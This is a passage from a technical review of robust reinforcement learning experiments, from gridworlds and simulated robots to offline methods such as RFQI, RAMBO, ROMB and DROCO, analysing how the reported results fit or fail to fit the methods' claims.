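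A radius of 0.7 is also suspiciously large. In the training model, the agent has at most a 0.4 probability of reaching the goal from a neighbouring tile, so an adversary that can move 0.7 of the probability could always keep the agent from the goal. If the reward depends on arriving there, every policy has a robust return of zero, and the robust objective doesn't distinguish between them. The clear results suggest that the program treated the reward or the radius differently, for example by crediting the expected reward before the adversary acts.

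To tune the radius, Panaganti and Kalathil did a separate run in which they computed the exact robust policy for 16 total-variation radii from 0.1 to 1.6 and tested each policy with random-action probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5. The policy for a radius of 1.2 did best most often. But total variation, as they define it, can't exceed 1, so every radius from 1.0 upwards gives the same uncertainty set, containing all possible kernels. Either the program used another scale, such as the total absolute change, which is twice as large, or 1.2 beat 1.0 by chance.

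The tuning run used the same games to choose the radius of 1.2 and to measure its success rate, so it can't show how well that radius would do on new perturbations. If all 16 radii were equally good, with success rates near 50% and 1,000 games each, the highest measured rate would still be about 3 percentage points above the true rate by chance. The main comparison used a radius of 0.7, so it doesn't depend on the tuning run.

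A robust policy can do better under random perturbations as well as worst-case ones. In their two-step problem, Li and colleagues also drew the increase in the transition probabilities uniformly from the allowed range, and the robust policy again earned more on average when the range was fairly large. A uniform draw averages half the maximum, so the robust policy breaks even at a range of about 0.04, compared with 0.02 in the worst case.

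### Moving the lava

The map in FrozenLake was the same in training and testing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included an early test in which the map changes. An agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which moves one cell up or down at random in the test. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step.

A path right beside the lava is safe after a shift in only one direction. The robust solution is a path one cell further away, which is safe after a shift in either direction. This detour takes two extra steps, so it scores 2 points less in training, but it avoids losing the 50-point goal in half of the tests.

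Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each of their environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they struggled to reach the maximum return in the robustness problems, which include the lava world. Leike and colleagues trained 20 agents per environment and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variance, which inflates the reported averages and could hide the failures that a robustness test should find.

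Unlike a longer pole, the moved bridge is visible to the agent, which observes the whole grid. A policy can therefore succeed either by reacting to the lava it sees or by keeping a safe distance from it. Training on a single map does little to teach the first skill, because the agent can predict where the lava is from its own position alone. Leike and colleagues point out that training on many different maps would make the test much easier.

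*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models scored strongly negative in the same environment before training. Their reward rose steadily during reinforcement learning, and their validation scores followed closely. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also succeeded. These results are evidence of generalisation to new dynamics only if the validation maps were absent from training.

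Newer gridworlds change the map in other ways. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places new obstacles across the path that was best in training, or keeps a gate closed until the third time step. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in dynamics from other changes. In one test, obstacles that stand still in training move one cell per step. Other tests alter the rewards, the observations or the starting position.

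### When training without noise works better

All these experiments treat a mismatch between training and testing as a handicap. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases where it helped. The name comes from tennis, where a player might learn the basic strokes faster indoors, without wind, even if the match is outdoors.

They built small grid versions of three Atari games, PacMan, Pong and Breakout, and computed the full transition function of each. They then added random noise to every entry and rescaled:

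$$P_{\delta}(s_j \mid s_i, a) = \frac{|S|\,P(s_j \mid s_i, a) + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_{j} \delta_{ij}}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta_{ij}$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). The noise makes previously impossible transitions possible. About half the draws are negative, which would give some of these transitions negative probabilities. If the program sets the negative probabilities to zero, the game jumps to an arbitrary state in about 4% of steps with low noise and 17% with high noise.

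Bono and colleagues compared agents on 60 game variants (33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout) with different maps, noise levels and opponent behaviours. For each comparison, one agent trained and tested on the noisy game, while another trained on the noise-free game and tested on the noisy one. The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, which store a value for every state-action pair in a table. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

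On one PacMan map, the agents trained without noise did better at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both exploration strategies tested. In Pong and Breakout, they did as well or better. The effect also appeared with more natural changes to the game. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. On another PacMan map, however, the agents trained with noise did better.

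Bono and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. For each pair of agents, they measured the percentage of state-action pairs that only one of the two had visited. This percentage was higher on average in the games where training on the noisy version worked better. When both agents had visited mostly the same state-action pairs, the one trained without noise did as well or better.

The reported correlations don't fit this explanation as stated. The paper defines the reward gap as the noise-free agent's reward minus the other agent's, so the gap should shrink as exploration differs more, giving a negative correlation. The reported correlations are positive, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. Reversing the sign in the definition would resolve this, but the correlations would still be modest. Different exploration can explain why the noise-free agent sometimes loses, but the explanation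 doesn't account for its wins, since similar exploration predicts a tie.

The noise formula suggests why it wins. The noise term doesn't depend on the action. If the game jumps to a random state with probability $\varepsilon$ whatever the agent does, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + \varepsilon\,\bar{v}\Big]$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average value of the states it jumps to. The last term is the same for every action, so the noise acts mostly like a lower discount factor and hardly changes which action is best. It does make the best action harder to find. Suppose two actions lead to states worth 10 and 9, and the game jumps in 17% of steps to states whose values average 5 with a standard deviation of 5. The agent then needs about 80 tries of each action before the difference in their average outcomes is twice its standard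 error. Without jumps or other randomness, one try of each is enough.

On this account, the indoor-training effect concerns the speed of learning. When agents trained on the noisy game did worse, they had not found its best policy within 1,000 episodes, so longer training might remove the effect. Bono and colleagues also leave open whether it extends to deep reinforcement learning.

Training should therefore match the test in any respect that changes the best action. In Cliff Walking, a higher chance of slipping makes the edge a bad route, and an agent trained without slipping would have no reason to avoid it. The agent must also visit the states that matter during training, which two of the robust learners in the two-step problem failed to do. If a simpler environment meets both conditions, an agent may learn more from it than from the test environment in the same number of episodes. A policy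 trained on the test model is therefore a reliable upper limit on other policies' performance only if its training has converged.

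## Parameter sweeps on simulated robots

Panaganti and Kalathil computed the best robust policy for a gambling game, but nobody can do this for a simulated robot, so experimenters can only compare trained policies with each other. In the studies below, researchers tested methods they had proposed themselves. Most trained their policies on standard physics and then changed the mass, friction or limb lengths.

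### Forces in training, mass and friction in the test

Pinto and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2017 with RARL, in which an adversary applies forces to the robot during training. They used five simulated robots: an inverted pendulum on a cart, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They kept mass and friction at their standard values throughout training. The baseline was TRPO, an ordinary learning algorithm that RARL also used to train both the robot's policy and the adversary. For each robot, they trained 50 policies with different random seeds.

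The next tests varied the simulated physics. One changed the mass of the pendulum or of the robot's torso, another changed friction, and a third changed both together for the hopper and HalfCheetah. The tests left out the swimmer because neither change affected it much. RARL's policies performed significantly better at new masses. When friction differed from its training value, the ordinary policies' returns fell sharply and RARL's fell less. When both parameters changed, RARL's policies got significantly higher returns at most but not all combinations.

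The table gives the return of the best policy from each method with nothing changed.

| Task | Ordinary (TRPO) | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −0.7% |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8.0% |

RARL lost almost no performance under the original physics when only the best of many trained policies was kept. Averaged over all the policies, it did better than TRPO on all four of the harder tasks, including the hopper and the swimmer. Ordinary training can evidently find hopper policies as good as RARL's, but it finds them less often. If the mass and friction curves also average over all the policies, some of RARL's lead there comes from ordinary runs that already performed badly under the original physics. The choice of baseline also matters. When Zouitine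 and colleagues tested RARL and TD3, a newer ordinary algorithm, on the two-legged runner, RARL had the lower mean return.

### Altered actions in training, mass in the test

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* gave the adversary partial control over the agent's actions. The baseline was DDPG, an ordinary algorithm for continuous actions. Every setting had five training runs at the standard mass. Each final policy then ran for 100 episodes, without the adversary, at masses not used in training. Another sweep replaced the policy's chosen action with a random one at varying rates.

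On most of the robots, both the replacement version and the blended version beat DDPG under these changes. They also beat it with nothing changed, so robustness did not reduce their nominal performance. An exception was the inverted pendulum, where the replacement version did poorly.

The experimenters tuned the robust versions on the hopper, trying five values of the adversary's share $\alpha$, four update ratios and three kinds of exploration. The replacement version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse outside that range. The blended version often did well, but small changes in its settings could change the result radically, and the experimenters found no clear pattern. This makes it harder to use on a new robot, although one fixed group of settings transferred to most of the other robots.

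### Varying the mass in training as well

Curi and colleagues also ran a mass sweep, but in their method, RH-UCRL, the mass varied during training. An adversary chose it from the same range that the test later covered. For most robots, this range was 0.001 to 2 times the standard mass. For the swimmer it was 0.5 to 1.5 times, because more extreme masses caused numerical errors in the simulator.

Over five runs, RH-UCRL's return stayed nearly constant across the range of masses on every robot except the walker. The non-robust baseline, H-UCRL, explores in the same way but has no adversary and trained only at the standard mass. Its return fell when the mass changed, most of all on HalfCheetah. The sweep tested H-UCRL on masses it hadn't trained on but stayed within RH-UCRL's training range, so the difference between them can't show that worst-case training extends to new physics. Domain randomization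 and EPOpt, which trains on the worst of its randomly drawn simulators, are fairer comparisons because they also varied the mass during training. They had 1,000 training episodes to RH-UCRL's 200, but they used a different learning algorithm, PPO, which needs more data.

When a new adversary applied forces to each frozen policy, no method had the best average return on every robot, but RH-UCRL clearly had the best worst-case return. RARL did poorly, though this may be mainly because it learns little from a small amount of data. It trained on 250 batches of four episodes, while Pinto and colleagues had run 500 iterations on most tasks.

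### One EWoK policy against many changes

Wang and colleagues tested the widest set of physical changes. Their method, EWoK, keeps the physics fixed during training. The table lists what they changed in the tests.

| Task | Changed quantity | Training value | Test range | Multiple of training value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Noise in cart position (standard deviation) | 0.01 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 10 |
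| Cart and pole | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.15 to 3.0 | 1.5 to 30 |
| Cart and pole | Pole length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 5.0 | 0.5 to 10 |
| Cart and pole | Cart mass | 1 | 0.25 to 5.0 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Cart and pole | Gravity | 9.8 | 0.1 to 30 | 0.01 to 3.1 |
| Walker | Mean of action noise | 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | – |
| Walker | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.44 to 2.2 |
| Walker | Torso length | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.33 to 2.3 |
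| Walker | Joint damping | 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 | 1 to 100 |

On the cart and pole, the same EWoK policies were tested on all five changes, while each domain-randomization policy was specialized for one. The EWoK policies still scored higher than both the specialized and the ordinary policies once a parameter moved away from its training value. This held for both learning algorithms, Double DQN and PPO.

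The specialists' loss is surprising, since each had trained on the quantity that changed. One possible reason is the short training. Double DQN had 50,000 time steps, or about 100 episodes of 500 steps, and for a specialist these were spread over a range of poles or carts. A longer run might have favoured domain randomization. The scores are interquartile means, which would hide complete failures in up to 10 of the 40 Double DQN runs.

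The walker is a two-legged robot from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues trained it to stand, walk and run, with ten runs of the SAC algorithm and five of TD3. During training, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 disturbed its actions. When the tests shifted the mean of this noise, EWoK's return fell less than the ordinary policies' and ended clearly higher. When the tests changed limb lengths and joint damping, EWoK was generally better, though less clearly.

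The largest noise shifts probably go beyond anything EWoK met in training. A shift of 0.3 is 1.5 standard deviations. If it applies to all six of the walker's actions, its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training noise is

$$6 \times \frac{0.3^2}{2 \times 0.2^2} = 6.75$$

EWoK picked each next state from 10 draws, so it could not make any outcome more than 10 times as likely as under the nominal dynamics. That limits the divergence to $\log 10 = 2.3$, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.18 in every action. The comparison is rough because the simulator may clip large actions, which would weaken the shift.

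Wang and colleagues attribute EWoK's lower performance under nominal dynamics in the running task to the trade-off inherent in optimising for the worst case. The reward rules may explain why they single out running. In the Control Suite, standing and walking earn the full reward once the robot is upright and has reached a modest speed, so a cautious gait can still earn it. Running requires a much higher speed for the full reward.

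### Temperature and number of draws

Wang and colleagues varied EWoK's temperature $\kappa$ and its number of draws $N$ on the walker tasks and tested the policies under shifted action noise. A lower, more pessimistic temperature generally improved returns under perturbation. On the running task, a high temperature gave a high nominal return, but the return dropped sharply when the noise shifted.

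Too low a temperature made policies overly conservative, and the right setting depended on the task, partly because reward scales differ. Doubling every reward doubles every value, which has the same effect on the resampling as halving the temperature. A temperature that suits one reward scale may therefore be far too pessimistic for another.

Raising the number of draws brought no steady improvement, perhaps because it also makes the adversary stronger.

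Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 and 10 draws for all three walker tasks and both learning algorithms, so they can't have fitted these settings closely to each test. But the experiments that varied temperature and draws used shifted noise, so the results on damping and limb length are better evidence of generalisation than those on shifted noise.

### When one disturbance imitates another

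None of this explains why pushing a hopper's foot should prepare it for a slippery floor. Part of the answer comes from mechanics. Take a body of mass $m$ that an upward force $F$ accelerates at a rate $a$, and add a mass $\Delta m$. Its equation of motion, $(m+\Delta m)\,a = F - (m+\Delta m)\,g$, rearranges to

$$m a = F - m g - \Delta m\,(g + a)$$

The heavier body therefore moves as the original would under an additional downward force of $\Delta m\,(g+a)$. An adversary that can apply this force can imitate the extra mass.

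In their tests with forces, Curi and colleagues let the adversary push the hopper's torso with a force of up to 10 in each direction. If the unit is the newton, this equals the weight of about 1 kilogram, or 29% of the 3.53-kilogram torso that Pinto and colleagues list as standard. But a landing hopper might accelerate upwards at 20 metres per second squared, and at that moment the same force can imitate only 0.34 kilograms. If training found the exact best policy against these forces, its robust return would also be a lower bound for a torso up to 0.34 kilograms heavier, as long as no landing was harder than this. (The calculation ignores the effect of the extra mass on rotation.)

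Friction works similarly. Pinto and colleagues found that their adversary had learned to push horizontally against the hopper's motion while its foot was in the air, and to push upward when the foot touched the ground, which reduced friction. The greatest friction force a floor can supply is the friction coefficient times the load on the foot, so an upward push of 30% of that load weakens the grip as much as a 30% lower coefficient does. RARL's policy had in effect trained on slippery floors, although the coefficient never changed.

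For EWoK's walker, joint damping most closely matches the noise in the walker's actions, because damping is a torque against the joint's motion and the noise also changes the torques at the joints. A longer thigh changes the robot's leverage and balance, which torques can imitate less well. The slower leg joints in the pessimistic world model of Herremans and colleagues likewise resemble those of a hopper with heavier legs.

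Such imitation is impossible in EWoK's cart-and-pole experiment. Wang and colleagues added noise only to the cart's position, so the candidate next states differed only in that position. A heavier pole changes the speeds of the cart and the pole, which had no noise. EWoK could not have trained on anything like a heavier pole at any temperature setting, and no KL set around its training model contains one, so its advantage in those tests must come from something else.

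### Wider safety margins

A policy trained against an adversary may stay further from failure, which would help against many kinds of change. In Cliff Walking, for example, EWoK learned a route that kept away from the edge.

The cart could work the same way. In the simulator, an episode ends if the cart gets 2.4 metres from the centre of its track. States near this limit have lower value, so EWoK's resampling tends to nudge the cart outwards. A nudge of 0.01 metres per step, one standard deviation of the noise, would carry the cart from the centre to the limit in 240 steps if the policy didn't correct for it, so the policy has to learn to keep bringing the cart back.

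Keeping the cart near the centre of the track would help with a long pole. The simulator's length parameter is the distance from the hinge to the middle of the pole. When the pole tilts by 10 degrees, its middle is 0.09 metres to one side of the hinge at the nominal length of 0.5, and 0.87 metres at a length of 5.0. The cart has to travel roughly that far to get back underneath. A policy that stays near the centre may have enough room to do this with the long pole, but one that normally lets the cart wander near the end of the track will run out.

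Room on the track helps less with stronger gravity, which makes the pole fall faster but doesn't move its middle further to the side. EWoK still did better under stronger gravity, so room on the track can't be the whole explanation.

The four papers score their sweeps by return, which only indirectly measures a policy's margin, meaning how far it stays from falling. Experimenters could test the explanation by recording each policy's margin under the nominal dynamics and checking whether policies with wider margins do better when the physics changes.

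Safety margins usually reduce performance, since a robot that holds back to stay balanced can't run as fast. EWoK's lower nominal return on the running task is consistent with this. RARL and action-robust training improved performance even without perturbation, which doesn't fit this explanation unless ordinary training had failed to find a good policy.

### More varied training states

An adversary also pushes the agent into states it would rarely reach alone. For example, to bring a nudged cart back towards the centre, the agent must first let the pole lean inwards, so it gets more practice with a tilted pole. If this explanation is right, the adversary helps by supplying better data, and the agent doesn't need to be pessimistic about the future.

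The paper on action-robust training includes a control experiment that separates two effects of the adversary. In the main experiments, the adversary altered the executed actions, which changed the states the robot visited. It also affected the learning update, which valued every state as if the adversary would keep interfering. In the control experiment, the agent acted alone while collecting data, and the adversary affected only the update.

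The blended version kept its gain without the adversary's data, which had added only a little stability, but the replacement version needed both the data and the robust update. In another experiment, the replacement version beat the ordinary baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally relies on for exploration, evidently because the adversary's interventions provided enough variety.

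The control leaves out one combination, an ordinary learning update on data that the adversary has influenced. If that combination had performed as well as the replacement version, varied data alone would explain that version's gain. The non-robust agent in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* comes closer to this missing test, and it still did poorly with more varied data. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that varied states explain all of the robustness, but they used different robots and kinds of adversary from EWoK's, so this conclusion may not apply to EWoK.

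### Better optimisation

A robust method may simply be better at finding a good policy. Its curve would then lie above the ordinary policy's at every perturbation level, including zero, and the gap would have little to do with changed physics. The action-robust results partly fit this pattern. The paper interprets the gain without perturbation as implicit regularisation, meaning that training against an adversary improves learning in general. In that case, a fair measure of robustness would be how much the gap widens as the physics changes.

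In Curi and colleagues' experiments on swinging up a pendulum, agents had to explore well to learn the task, and training against an adversary added robustness that exploration alone did not. The pendulum starts every episode hanging straight down, so an agent that explores too little never discovers how to raise it. The robust baselines, which did not explore deliberately, never learned to swing it up, even with no perturbation. H-UCRL and RH-UCRL both did. As the adversary gained more power over the pendulum, H-UCRL's return fell further than RH-UCRL's. When the adversary controlled mass or gravity, RH-UCRL had again trained on varied physics.

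In EWoK's temperature experiments on the running task, the policies shared a learning algorithm but differed in how pessimistic the resampling was. A high temperature gave a better nominal return but a worse return under shifted noise. This is evidence against the explanation that low temperatures merely improved optimisation, which should have raised both returns.

These experiments don't show how much of EWoK's advantage comes from wider margins and how much from more varied states, because the temperature affects both what the agent learns from and where it goes next. The two would be easy to separate, since the simulator supplies several candidate next states at every step for the same state and action. The algorithm could store a low-value candidate for learning but continue the episode from a random one, so that the agent learned pessimistically from ordinary episodes. It could also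 store a random candidate and continue from a low-value one. The agent would then visit the harder states without learning to expect the worst, and a sweep over pole length and gravity would show how much of EWoK's advantage remained.

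## Policies learned from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed dataset of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Another policy, called the behaviour policy, chose the actions, and the learner can't try any of its own. It therefore can't draw several next states from one state, as EWoK does, or train while an adversary pushes the robot, as RARL does.

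The learner therefore never knows the data-generating model and can only estimate it. In a perturbed test, the frozen policy faces two mismatches. With $\hat{P}$ for the estimate, $P$ for the data-generating model and $\tilde{P}$ for the test model, the total loss splits into

$$J_{\hat{P}}^{\pi} - J_{\tilde{P}}^{\pi} = \big(J_{\hat{P}}^{\pi} - J_{P}^{\pi}\big) + \big(J_{P}^{\pi} - J_{\tilde{P}}^{\pi}\big)$$

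The first bracket is estimation error and the second is the effect of the perturbation. In the fast and slow problem, suppose a log contains 200 fast steps and two crashes. The estimated crash probability is 0.01, but the true probability is 0.02 under the dynamics that produced the log and 0.05 on the test road. The estimated return of fast driving is 9.17, but the true return is 8.47 under the logged dynamics and 6.90 on the test road. Estimation error accounts for 0.70 of the shortfall and the perturbation for 1.58. A longer log would reduce the estimation error but not the effect of the perturbation.

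### Missing data and changed dynamics

Estimates are worst for actions that the log rarely contains. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value will often pick one it has overestimated, and offline it cannot try the action and correct the estimate. Most offline methods are therefore pessimistic about poorly covered actions. One way to be pessimistic is to maximise the worst-case return over all models that fit the data. This looks just like the robust problem but can lead to the opposite decision.

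Suppose the log contains 10,000 fast steps, 200 of them ending in a crash, and no slow steps. The crash probability of fast driving, a range estimated from these data, is between about 0.017 and 0.023, so driving fast is worth at least 8.30. Since the log has no slow steps, it is consistent with slow driving always causing a crash on the first step, which would make driving slow worth 0.8. A learner that is pessimistic about missing data therefore drives fast. A learner that is given the nominal dynamics and prepares for a crash probability of up to 0.05 drives slow, because driving slow is worth 8.0 and driving fast only 6.90.

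An uncertainty set of models that fit the recorded data shrinks as the log grows, but one meant to cover worn joints or icy roads should stay the same size even if the learned nominal model is perfectly accurate.

### RFQI

Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) is an ordinary offline algorithm that repeatedly fits a function $Q(s,a)$ to the targets $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in the recorded next state. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) replace these targets with worst-case targets and call the resulting algorithm RFQI.

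The difficulty is that the worst case is a minimum over many kernels, while the data come from only one. For a total-variation set of radius $\rho$, they rewrite the minimum so that it needs only an average under the nominal kernel:

$$\min_{q} \sum_{s'} q(s')V(s') = \max_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[\max(\eta - V(s'),\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

This form assumes a fail state worth 0, such as one where a robot has collapsed and can't get up. In the earlier example, the next states were worth 0, 5 and 10, with nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With $\rho = 0.1$, the best $\eta$ is 10, and the right side is $9 - 2.5 = 6.5$, the same worst-case average as before.

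The best $\eta$ differs between state-action pairs, so RFQI trains a second network, $g(s,a)$, to supply it. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of transitions from the dataset and estimate $V(s')$ for each.
2. Train $g$ to minimise the average of $\max(g - V(s'), 0) - (1-\rho)g$.
3. Compute the targets $r + \gamma\big[(1-\rho)g - \max(g - V(s'), 0)\big]$.
4. Fit $Q$ to these targets by least squares.

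Panaganti and colleagues prove that the shortfall in robust return shrinks as the dataset grows, apart from errors that remain because the networks can't represent every function. The proof assumes that the data cover every state-action pair that any policy could reach under the nominal model. The program handles missing data separately, by considering only actions similar to the recorded ones. The FQI baseline has the same restriction, so the comparison isolates the effect of the worst-case target.

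Both algorithms trained on the same data. The table gives the approximate returns reported for three perturbations.

| Robot | Change in the test | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Foot joint stiffness 15 instead of 0 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper | Joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | One parameter changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

On the cart and pole, RFQI's return was 75% higher than FQI's when random actions replaced 40% of the policy's own. But Panaganti and colleagues report that the two methods did about equally well when they changed the hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness, or HalfCheetah's joint damping or joint friction. They suspect that the data weren't representative with respect to those parameters.

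RFQI's gains may not come from preparing for changed dynamics. These simulators are noiseless, so each state-action pair has only one next state. The best $\eta$ is then $V(s')$ itself, and the target becomes

$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)V(s')$$

This is the ordinary target with a lower discount factor. For the cart and the hopper, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\rho$ was 0.5, so the lower factor was 0.495. In effect, the adversary makes the robot collapse with probability 0.5 at every step, whatever the robot does. The target does not depend on whether the foot is stiff or loose. If $g$ is inaccurate, the targets are lower still.

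A lower discount factor limits how far errors in the value estimates build up. A constant error of 1 in every target can grow to 100 at a discount of 0.99, but only to about 2 at 0.495. RFQI may therefore do better partly because its value errors build up less. Running ordinary FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 on the same data would test this.

### RAMBO

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, adapt the idea of RARL to recorded data, with a learned model of the environment as the adversary:

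1. The algorithm fits a neural network to the data, to predict the next state and reward.
2. The policy runs for a few steps in this model, starting from recorded states, and trains on a mixture of real and generated transitions.
3. The algorithm changes the model to lower the policy's value, while still requiring it to predict the recorded transitions well.
4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate.

For step 3, the algorithm needs the gradient of the policy's value with respect to the model's parameters $\phi$:

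$$\nabla_{\phi} V = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_{\phi} \log \hat{P}_{\phi}(s', r \mid s,a)\big]$$

The first bracket is positive when an outcome is better than expected. Moving against the gradient makes such outcomes less likely and worse-than-expected ones more likely.

The requirement to fit the data approximates an uncertainty set containing every model whose squared total-variation distance from the fitted model, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs, is at most $\xi$. Actions that the log never contains don't enter the average, so the adversary can make their outcomes arbitrarily bad. Rare actions are only weakly constrained. If one recorded step in a thousand was slow, a bound of $\xi = 0.001$ would let the adversary turn every slow step into a crash. If it changed the fast steps instead, it could raise their crash probability by only about 0.03.

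RAMBO's pessimism and its guarantee both mainly concern missing data. With high probability, its set of candidate models contains the dynamics that produced the recorded data, so the policy's worst-case value over that set is a lower bound on its return under those dynamics.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, and report that it outperformed the best existing methods. These tests used unperturbed dynamics, so they measure how well RAMBO learns from limited data rather than how well its policies work on a changed robot.

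### ROMB

The worst model depends on the policy, but each update in RAMBO treats the other player as fixed. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes training unstable and the policy too conservative. Their method, ROMB (ROMBRL in the paper), treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower that responds to it. The policy's update anticipates the response:

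$$\nabla_{\theta} J - \big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}\big)^{\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\phi}\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\nabla_{\phi} J$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the policy and the model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the return $J$ plus a penalty for straying from the data. The first term is the effect of changing the policy with the model fixed. The second is the effect of how the model changes in response.

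The final version also adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. In that version, the correction from the second term vanishes once the model is the worst one in the set for the current policy, because a small move along the edge of the set no longer changes the return.

ROMB's uncertainty set limits the average KL divergence from the fitted model over the data. It uses the opposite direction of the divergence from EWoK's set, so it can allow events that the log doesn't contain. For example, if a log of fast steps had no crashes, a radius of 0.05 would still allow a crash probability of up to 0.049.

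Here too, the theory bounds the policy's shortfall in the model that generated the data. The bound loosens as the radius of the uncertainty set grows, so the best radius is just large enough to contain the true dynamics. With ten times as many records of the same state-action pairs, that radius falls to roughly a tenth. A large dataset would therefore leave almost no room in the set for changes such as a heavier torso or a stiffer joint.

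Chen, Xu and colleagues perturbed the dynamics in their tests only by adding Gaussian noise to every state transition, with a standard deviation of 5% of the change in state. They report that ROMB had the best results among the compared methods on 12 noisy D4RL tasks and on three tasks in a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Without noise, ROMB did about as well as the best existing methods and better than RAMBO.

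Independent noise like this mostly cancels out over an episode, so it is a milder test than a motor that is always 5% too weak.

### DROCO

An engineer may have a little data from a real robot and a lot from an imperfect simulator. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, call these the target and source domains. Their method, DROCO, has to handle the difference between the two during training and changes to the robot, such as wear, after training.

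DROCO applies the ordinary target to data from the target domain and a pessimistic one to data from the source. It first trains seven neural networks on the target data to predict the next state. For each source transition, every network predicts where the target robot would have ended up, and the algorithm finds the lowest value among the seven predictions. The new target is

$$r + \gamma\Big[V(s') - \beta\big(V(s') - \min_i V(s'_i)\big)\Big]$$

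where $s'$ is the recorded next state and $s'_i$ is the prediction of network $i$. At $\beta = 1$ this uses the lowest value alone, and at $\beta = 0$ it is the ordinary target. DROCO also limits the influence of very large errors when it fits the values to source data.

The seven predictions differ most where target data are scarce, so this pessimism, too, partly reflects estimation error. Qiao and colleagues derive the method from a Wasserstein set, which limits the average distance that next states can be moved. They state that the set's worst case equals the lowest value within a fixed distance of each next state, but this is not true in general, because some next states can be moved farther than the average. For example, with a radius of 0.1, an adversary could leave the robot in place 90% of the time and move it one unit the other 10%, perhaps off a ledge that a search within 0.1 of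 the next state would miss.

For the main tests, the source robots had damaged joints or altered body parts, and the target data were a tenth of the usual D4RL dataset. Qiao and colleagues then perturbed the target robot in three ways. Kinematic changes restrict its joints, and morphological changes alter the size of its body parts. The third perturbation searches near each next state for the state with the lowest estimated value and puts the robot there. This is a dynamic adversary because it acts at every step, although it looks only one step ahead. It also closely resembles DROCO's training target. If the search uses each policy's own value estimates, a policy with poor estimates faces a weaker attack.

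The table shows HalfCheetah scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. OTDF and IGDF are existing methods that combine data from two domains without preparing for changes in dynamics at test time. Most of the perturbed scores are calculated from the unperturbed scores and the reported percentage drops.

| Test | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
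| Easy kinematic change | 54.4 (−19.3%) | below 39.8 (over −50%) | below 23.8 (over −50%) |
| Easy morphological change | 39.0 (−42.1%) | 29.9 (−62.4%) | 10.0 (−78.9%) |
| Low-value states, largest scale | 41.9 (−37.9%) | 21.0 (−73.6%) | 7.6 (−84.0%) |

DROCO scores 12.2 points less than OTDF on the unperturbed robot, but it has the highest score under every perturbation in the table, so its smaller drops in score aren't just due to a low starting score. Over all 16 tasks with kinematic differences between the domains, its total unperturbed score was 14% higher than OTDF's.

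The kinematic test restricted joints, and these policies had already learned from source data with a restricted joint, recorded on a HalfCheetah whose back thigh joint had 1% of its normal range. Qiao and colleagues offer this as the reason DROCO lost more performance under morphological changes, which the source data didn't contain.

The penalty was also small: $\beta$ was 0.1 for this HalfCheetah task, so the target moved only a tenth of the way from the ordinary value to the lowest one. When Qiao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 on every task, policies became marginally more robust but scored slightly lower without perturbation. Limiting the influence of large errors improved robustness under every type of perturbation, which suggests that better value estimates explain part of DROCO's advantage.

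### The amount of data and its coverage

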